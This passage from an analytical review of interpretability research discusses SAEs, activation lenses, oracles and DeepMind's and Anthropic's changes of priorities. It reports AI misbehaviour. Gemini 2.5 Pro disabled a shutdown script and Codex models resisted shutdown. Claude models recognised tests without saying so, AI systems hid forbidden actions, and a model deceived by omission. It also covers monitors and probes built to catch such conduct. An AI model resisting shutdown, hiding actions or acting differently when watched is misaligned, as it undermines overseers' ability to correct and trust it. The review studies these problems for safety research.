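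That judgement is fair to the steering but a little harsh on the rest of the work. The SAE comparison was one of two findings that led Anthropic to focus on test awareness, and it supplied evidence about cases where the model did not mention being tested. The audit also relied on the field's concepts and habits, such as treating a belief about the situation as a direction and testing random directions as a control. But the idea that concepts are directions is older than SAEs, and Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trace it to 2013 work on word representations. The field deserves credit for this audit, though SAEs, its most expensive tool, played only a supporting part.

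### Later system cards

Internal audits have since become more common at Anthropic. In another system card, Anthropic reported a further attempt to suppress test awareness and used latents to investigate cases where a model had deceived people by omission. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, lists analyses of the model's internals alongside tests of its ability to evade safeguards.

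The test awareness that the Sonnet 4.5 audit exposed persists in Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic found that the newer model mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely separated tests from real use. So far this awareness has had only modest effects on its behaviour. Interpretability helped to measure the problem, but solving it will probably also require more realistic tests.

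Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe how SAEs are usually used in this work. Staff find a transcript in which a model does something worrying and look for important latents that were active in it. They can then use those latents as probes on other transcripts, or build an attribution graph of the behaviour. So somebody has usually noticed the problem before anyone uses the SAE, as Segerie predicted in 2023. The SAE helps explain the problem and find more cases of it.

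Even then, there are too many activations to read. If 100 latents are active on each token, a reply of 500 tokens produces 50,000 activations, many of them for syntax or particular words. Der and colleagues tried averaging the residual stream over a whole reply and training an SAE on the averages, which would leave 100 activations in this example.

They tested the idea on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model. When asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, an assistant wrongly answered 95. The ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE's top latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the averaged latents the more complete description of a reply 77% of the time. However, they were less useful for identifying which of ten replies they came from, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the ordinary latents.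 The averaged SAE is therefore better for summaries, but comparing two SAEs cannot show whether an auditor would learn more from either than from reading the transcript.

Nearly all the evidence from released models comes from companies reporting on their own tools. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5, designed many of the tests, chose the steering strengths by trial and error and judged the results. It published many unflattering results, including the weak predictions from its latents, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurements without the model's weights. Apollo Research tested Sonnet 4.5 independently and, as Fortune (2025) reported, could not rule out that test awareness partly explained its low rate of deception. This agrees with Anthropic's conclusion, but Apollo did not check the internal evidence for it. Emergent misalignment is better supported because other groups could study it in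 open models.

### Turning activations into text

Some newer methods convert activations into words without using the dictionary. The logit lens was an early example, but it doesn't account for how later layers transform an activation. Anthropic's Jacobian lens is designed to do so.

A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The Jacobian lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map for each layer. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a weakness of this average, which is that it counts every position equally even though some give very noisy tables. If three positions give values of 0.9, 1.1 and 10 for the same entry, the average is 4, although two of the three values are near 1.

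Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations into clusters, computes a table for each and learns how much weight to give it. In practice, the weights mostly discard bad clusters. The method also filters misleading words out of the results. In their tests, the J++ lens identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Both lenses depend on gradients, a much older tool than SAEs, but circuit research helped show what to look for in the middle of a model.

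Activation oracles, which Anthropic described in December 2025, use a language model to interpret activations. Like SAEs, natural language autoencoders aim to rebuild an activation from a simpler code, but their code is a written description instead of a list of latents. A person can read the description without first having to work out what individual latents mean.

With these methods, researchers also give up part of the understanding promised in the basic-science case. An oracle is itself a network that nobody fully understands, so its answers need checking and don't explain how the model works. A fluent description can also omit important information. Activation oracles outperformed SAEs in some auditing games, but neither they nor plain-language descriptions helped with the causal predictions that Karvonen and colleagues tested. For now, these tools are more useful for suggesting what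 to investigate than for establishing causes.

Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that methods for translating a model's internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. He added that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Other monitors use simpler methods. The detectors in *Constitutional Classifiers++* are linear probes, a method older than the recent work on SAEs and circuits. Rakuten's detector for personal data is the main example of an SAE probe that a company chose over strong alternatives. Monitors are the field's most practical result so far, and they rely mainly on the discovery that activations contain readable information about what a model is doing, not on a complete list of the model's features.

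## What research groups concluded and whether their reasoning holds

In 2025 and 2026, two of the groups that had invested most in SAEs changed their research priorities. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its SAE research in March 2025, and in December it announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Both groups knew the field firsthand, so their decisions are some evidence about the basic-science case, but the strength of that evidence depends on what they decided and why.

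### DeepMind's two decisions

Smith and colleagues announced their March decision to stop prioritizing fundamental SAE research for the time being alongside their negative results on detecting harmful intent. They would keep SAEs as one of their tools. They did not think that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them, but they thought the field's investment was out of proportion. Such a large investment had made most sense when SAEs seemed likely to transform the rest of interpretability, which they no longer expected.

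The team also described what could bring it back to SAE research, such as an unusually important and tractable project or real progress on the main flaws of SAEs. It could not tell which flaws were fundamental and which were fixable, and it saw Matryoshka SAEs as a hopeful sign. It advised people who stayed with SAEs to study these flaws instead of trying to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. The team turned to comparing models before and after training, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before they answer.

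The team had already lowered its ambitions in the March decision. Smith and colleagues doubted that a model has one true set of concepts to find. They thought an approximate understanding might be enough to explain a strange failure or to tell whether a model is faking good behaviour.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, went further that July, telling the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead. He had once given the field a low chance of being an "incredibly big deal", and now gave it a high chance of being a "medium big deal".

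On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Josh Engels and six colleagues set out their new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their focused projects now start from a problem that people must solve if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, is to go well. Because the problem usually concerns future models, the researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards solving it. They ask whether success at the task would convince them that they were closer to the real goal. For example, a lie detector that detects lies only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a badly chosen task and still miss strategic deception.

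Nanda and colleagues also recommended trying the simplest methods first. In one of their studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was treating the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown as conflicting. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals. The organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so confusion about priority may not explain every case.

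Under this approach, researchers may follow their curiosity for a set period, often about two weeks, and then must show that what they found makes some task possible. They can choose the task after exploring, and it can be as simple as correctly predicting what an intervention will do.

The team said it made the change mainly because AI was advancing quickly and safety problems that had been hypothetical were appearing in real models. The researchers also thought that interpretability's successes had come from very incomplete understanding, and that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach. They suspect that a network has some legible structure that explains the main features of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect its performance. Almost all the progress had been on the legible structure.

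They did not ask others to stop working on reverse engineering, and could not rule out that it would succeed with more time. They responded to the objection that they were giving up by saying that this was true in a strictly technical sense, but that making AGI go well did not require complete understanding.

### Anthropic's change of course

Olah's 2023 plan came from Anthropic, so a change there bears more directly on the basic-science case. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically pursued a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components and explaining how these interact. He reported that a complete account had proved difficult, and that over the past year the team had shifted substantially towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Most of this work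 now aims to monitor models for misalignment that they do not put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour.

Lindsey's reasons partly conflict with DeepMind's. Nanda's team had been impressed by how much it could learn from a model's written reasoning, though Nanda called this advantage fragile. A year later, Lindsey saw the advantage shrinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To explain such incidents, investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey's team was moving to practical work partly because it thought people now needed interpretability more.

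It kept some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training. Some of this research describes models at levels above their smallest components. Anthropic's page about the team includes studies of this kind, on emotion concepts and on a "workspace" that holds thoughts missing from Claude's output. Olah had warned against starting with the whole model, so claims at this level need especially careful tests.

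### What the decisions are worth as evidence

Both teams had spent years on SAEs and had their reputations tied to them, which makes their doubts more credible than those of a long-standing critic. They also knew about unpublished failed projects. But their decisions rested largely on publicly reported experiments, so treating the decisions as separate evidence counts much of the same evidence twice.

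The two decisions are not independent either. Nanda and colleagues used Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their main example and thanked Lindsey and Ameisen for comments on their draft. They also credited Casper, among others, with making many of their points earlier.

A team can decide that other work is more urgent without concluding that networks lack readable parts. DeepMind's decision about priorities is good evidence that SAEs had disappointed people who wanted them to work, but weaker evidence about whether another method will succeed.

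Other organisations made the opposite bet. According to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), the startup Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion to pursue a deep understanding of how models work. It had already used interpretability on another company's biological model to identify a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease. Investors' confidence is weak evidence that the science is right, but the Alzheimer's work shows a kind of benefit that tests on language models would not detect.

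Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, compared AI today to steam engines before thermodynamics. The comparison helps the basic-science case less than he intended, because engineers built useful steam engines for about a century before the theory existed, and the theory came largely from studying those engines.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, lead author on OpenAI's papers on GPT-4's dictionary and on sparse models, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he described as his personal opinion. He compared understanding a model's mechanisms to using a debugger, which shows programmers what is happening inside a program as it runs. Programmers without one often print a value here and there, learn little from each experiment, and can hold on to a wrong idea for a long time. A debugger may expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thought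 that understanding mechanisms could similarly settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is scheming.

Gao also expected AGI to look very different from current models. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of seeing when it will stop working than those who only know that it works.

Gao rejected the complaint that full understanding is too vague to measure. Researchers can, for example, replace a model's activations with ones simulated from written descriptions and check whether the model still performs well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests proposed, so researchers use easier tests, which they can make harder as methods improve. To show progress, Gao compared the 2022 circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" with his team's circuits in sparse models. The older circuit has over two dozen attention heads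 with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. The newer ones handle tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledged that the comparison is difficult because his team trained new models to be readable instead of explaining existing ones.

A score of zero on the strictest tests also means there is a long way to go. But Tigges and colleagues have since made progress on a test much like the one Gao described, by simulating neuron activations from descriptions.

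One commenter on Gao's post thought full understanding was impossible. No one can keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. This is also hard in practice because other parts of a network can compensate when researchers disable one. The commenter saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to be more reliable than other methods.

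A supporter replied that simpler methods can ultimately achieve less. If developers find an internal warning sign and train the model until the sign disappears, they may teach the model to hide the problem. Better understanding might let them fix the cause instead. The supporter considered a line of research promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

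Cammarata made a different argument in the October 2026 essay on readable neurons, in passages that thezvi quotes. He compared a network to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each explained neuron narrows down the possible explanations for its neighbours. Understanding a whole network could therefore be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety, such as those involved in deception. If he is right, working on one safety problem at a time is slower. He called his broader hope for the field highly speculative, and interpretability researchers, including Gao, reacted much more calmly than some other OpenAI staff. The rising number of neurons that dense models need per token also counts against his argument, because more neurons have to be explained together.

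### Whether anyone can plan a breakthrough

Richard Ngo, who had defended the field against Segerie in 2023, objected in a comment to the reasoning behind DeepMind's December decision. He thought that people who choose projects by their expected impact steer themselves away from important discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before they had invented their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. He later suggested that AI research had made the same mistake. Its early researchers tried to understand thinking, but in his view deep learning researchers set that aside for results that were easier to measure.

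People remember Newton and Darwin, like electricity and astronomy in the 2023 debate, because they succeeded. These examples show that great science can happen without a plan for its use, but not how often such research succeeds. Newton could also test his theory against the motions of the planets long before it had practical uses. Interpretability researchers can do something similar by predicting the effects of interventions, which DeepMind accepts as a proxy task under its new approach.

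Nanda and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They agreed that basic science may have rarer and larger payoffs, and wanted some of the field to pursue it, though they disagreed among themselves about how much. But they expected curiosity-driven work to be over-represented relative to its value, because many researchers enjoy it most. They therefore thought the next person to join the field should probably do something more practical.

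This is a reasonable argument about incentives, but they had no figures to support it, and they admitted that it was hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering was overcrowded. By December 2026, both DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams had moved towards practical work, so the case for moving one more researcher in that direction was weaker than a year earlier.

The Anthropic team is also a partial counterexample to the advice about tasks. Nanda and colleagues reported that Lindsey's team, which then had five members, usually followed their curiosity until they understood a behaviour. Lindsey's team found measurable tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful before then. Nanda's team considered them unusually successful at working this way and thought most researchers would need stricter limits.

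Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thought the outcome had been foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda, because he doubted it would work. In a comment on DeepMind's post, he thanked Nanda for being open about the change and blamed the field's long commitment on a culture of "genius worship" around Olah.

Hendrycks deserves credit for taking a position before the results came in, but leaving a topic off a list is not a precise forecast, and the results were mixed. Linear probes outperformed SAEs, but researchers also traced a two-step inference in a commercial model and found many neurons readable. DeepMind's team had predicted that SAE probes would do better on unfamiliar data, so the SAEs' loss was not obvious beforehand to people working on the problem. The criticism of the field's culture is harder to dismiss, because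 researchers left a few of its best-known examples unchecked for years.

### Results against a case without a deadline

Without a deadline, weak results cannot refute the basic-science case, but they can still make it less likely, and how much depends on what the case predicts. Suppose that someone gives an even chance to the claim that current SAEs are a major advance. If the claim is false, any one test goes against SAEs with probability 0.8, and if it is true, with probability 0.5. Four independent bad results multiply the odds by

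(0.5 ÷ 0.8)⁴ ≈ 0.15,

which lowers the chance from 50% to about 13%.

Early failures are almost as likely if interpretability will eventually be useful as if it won't. If a bad result has probability 0.75 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, the same four results lower the probability of eventual usefulness only from 50% to 44%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the results of 2024 and 2025 could justify DeepMind's view of SAEs and still be weak evidence about the long run. Several of the real tests also used the same Gemma models and dictionaries. If the four results count as only two independent ones, the chance that SAEs are a major advance falls to 28% instead of 13%.

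Smith and colleagues' assumption that a promising method should already make something new possible is too strict for a young science. An early microscope can be worse than a magnifying glass and still be worth improving. A fairer test is whether the method improves as people work on it. SAEs did poorly on this test, because designs that reconstructed activations much better were only slightly better as detectors. Circuit research did better, moving in two years from an incomplete circuit in GPT-2 to successful experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

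In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called finding out what models are thinking a task of overriding importance and set a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The goal looks difficult given Lindsey's caution about Anthropic's current monitors. If Anthropic misses it, that will count against his forecast and the claim about usefulness, but very little against the claims about units and mechanism.

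### Whether the tests were fair

In most of the tests that SAEs lost, the competing method had labels for exactly the concept being tested. This is a fair objection to comparisons on familiar data, but Smith and colleagues focused on unfamiliar data, where they had expected SAEs to do better. Their study fairly tested a claim that SAE researchers had found plausible, but it did not test whether SAEs can discover something nobody has labelled.

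The objection that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lost because the choice of task was unfair is only partly right. If it explained all the losses, SAEs should win when nobody supplies the concept. They won with headlines and speeches but not in *AuditBench*, and the result on audits matters more for safety.

Smith and colleagues drew only limited conclusions from any one task, because a success may come from a hand-picked case and a failure from a task that suits SAEs badly. Even several successes might not justify training them. They gave more weight to how hard it was to find any good uses for SAEs. This is a better argument than any single comparison, although it depends on how widely people had looked.

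Tests of understanding can also make a bad explanation look good. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the field to brain imaging in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using standard analyses, they found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because they had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. The same can happen with a dictionary. If it has 16,000 latents and a test gives a false match one time in a thousand, about 16 latents will appear to match a concept by chance.

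Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific rival explanations. They also recommend asking whether the available data could ever single out one explanation. The changing contents of SAE dictionaries suggest that the data could not do so for some questions about units.

Nanda gave Wiblin a good example of a missing rival explanation. David Bau's research group had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When someone asked how to get there, the model gave directions to Rome, as if the edit had replaced the old fact. But when someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered Rome. The edit had apparently added a new association strong enough to override the old one and much else. Both explanations predict the directions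 to Rome, so only the question about Obama could distinguish them.

Some researchers worry that proxy tasks will displace this kind of checking. A method that uses a model's internals takes more effort than prompting, so if only the score matters, teams will drop it whenever prompting does as well, even if it taught them something. The risk is real, and the best protection is to score understanding directly by testing predictions on which rival explanations disagree. *Zoom In* appealed to Thomas Kuhn's account of science when it argued against relying on benchmarks. But as a commenter on DeepMind's post pointed out, Kuhn also wrote that a paradigm gains its status by being more successful than its competitors at solving problems its practitioners consider acute.

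### Credit for probes and steering vectors

Much of the field's practical success has come from linear probes and steering vectors. Neither needs an SAE, so their success does not justify the work on SAEs. If anything, it shows that people could have met the same needs with fewer resources.

It is less clear whether this supports the wider basic-science case. Nanda and colleagues classify research by whether it uses a model's internals and whether it aims at understanding. Their team once did only work that met both conditions, and now accepts work that meets either. They class steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 as using internals for control, not as interpretability. Reading a model's written reasoning aims at understanding but doesn't use its internals.

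The wider definition is sensible for choosing projects, because a safety team should use whatever works, but it sets too low a standard for judging the basic-science case. That case rested on the prediction that understanding how networks work would lead to tools, so a tool that works without that understanding does not confirm it. Nanda's team is probably right that interpretability researchers have skills and habits that are useful on other problems, but people can acquire useful skills in a research programme whose main idea is wrong.

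There is a stronger case for counting natural language autoencoders as a benefit of SAE research. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model being studied. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. As with an SAE, nobody supplies labels. Kantamneni had earlier led the test of SAEs on 113 datasets, so at least one person brought lessons from that work to its successor.

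Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. It revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they checked their case studies with other methods. In an auditing game, agents that used the method did better than baselines and could succeed even without the target model's training data. This avoids a weakness of the 2025 game, whose training data described the hidden goal.

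The method keeps the SAE's training idea but not its readable units. Its developers acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the description may contain guesses about things the activation does not represent. SAE research therefore deserves some credit for a useful tool, but the tool's usefulness does not confirm that SAEs found the right parts.

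### What shorter timelines change

Nanda and colleagues based their advice partly on the possibility that AGI will arrive soon, which would make slow research less valuable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a basic project has a 20% chance of producing a benefit worth 100 after ten years, and a practical one has an 80% chance of producing a benefit worth 10 after one year. On average, the basic project is worth 20 and the practical one 8. Now suppose that a benefit counts only if it comes before powerful AI does. The basic project is still worth 16 if there is an 80% chance that powerful AI is more than ten years away, but only 4 if that chance is 20%, while the practical project is still worth nearly 8.

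In the example, the basic project still has a 20% chance of success, and its supporters may have been right to choose it when they expected more time. A team that changes its priorities because it now expects less time has not found a mistake in the scientific claims about units, scaling or mechanism. But the basic-science case was also practical advice to people worried about AI safety, and that advice depended on there being enough time for the uses to arrive.

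Faster AI progress can also shorten the research. AI agents already run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. In 2023 this work took people so long that Casper counted it against the field. If agents could do ten years of such research in two, the basic project in the example might again be the better choice. Gao's point about future models also favors basic research, because a quick fix for today's models loses its value if the next ones work differently, while general knowledge might still be useful.

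### If the field had not bet on SAEs

Researchers would probably have reached most of the field's practical results without SAEs, though they might have had less idea where to look. Researchers studying emergent misalignment, name recognition and test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 got results similar to those from SAEs by using probes or differences between activations.

The loss would have been greater in circuit research. Anthropic's attribution graphs grew directly out of SAE work and provided the best evidence about mechanism in a commercial model. Arora and colleagues later traced equally compact circuits through ordinary neurons, so SAEs were not the only way to do this, but it is uncertain whether anyone would have tried the alternative as early. The method for finding patterns in labelled text also depends on SAEs.

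These gains took money, time and attention. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that tens of millions of dollars went into the field after the early successes. Researchers in the field also spent much of their time on this work and gave less attention to other approaches, such as studying neurons directly.

The bet was reasonable in late 2023, when nobody knew whether the method would scale and researchers had to train some large dictionaries to find out. But as soon as those dictionaries existed, researchers could have carefully compared them with linear probes and steering vectors, using a small fraction of the compute needed to train them. Nanda and colleagues say one of their tactical errors was spending much of 2024 improving reconstruction and sparsity instead. They think testing SAEs on practical tasks would have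 shown them much sooner what SAEs could do.
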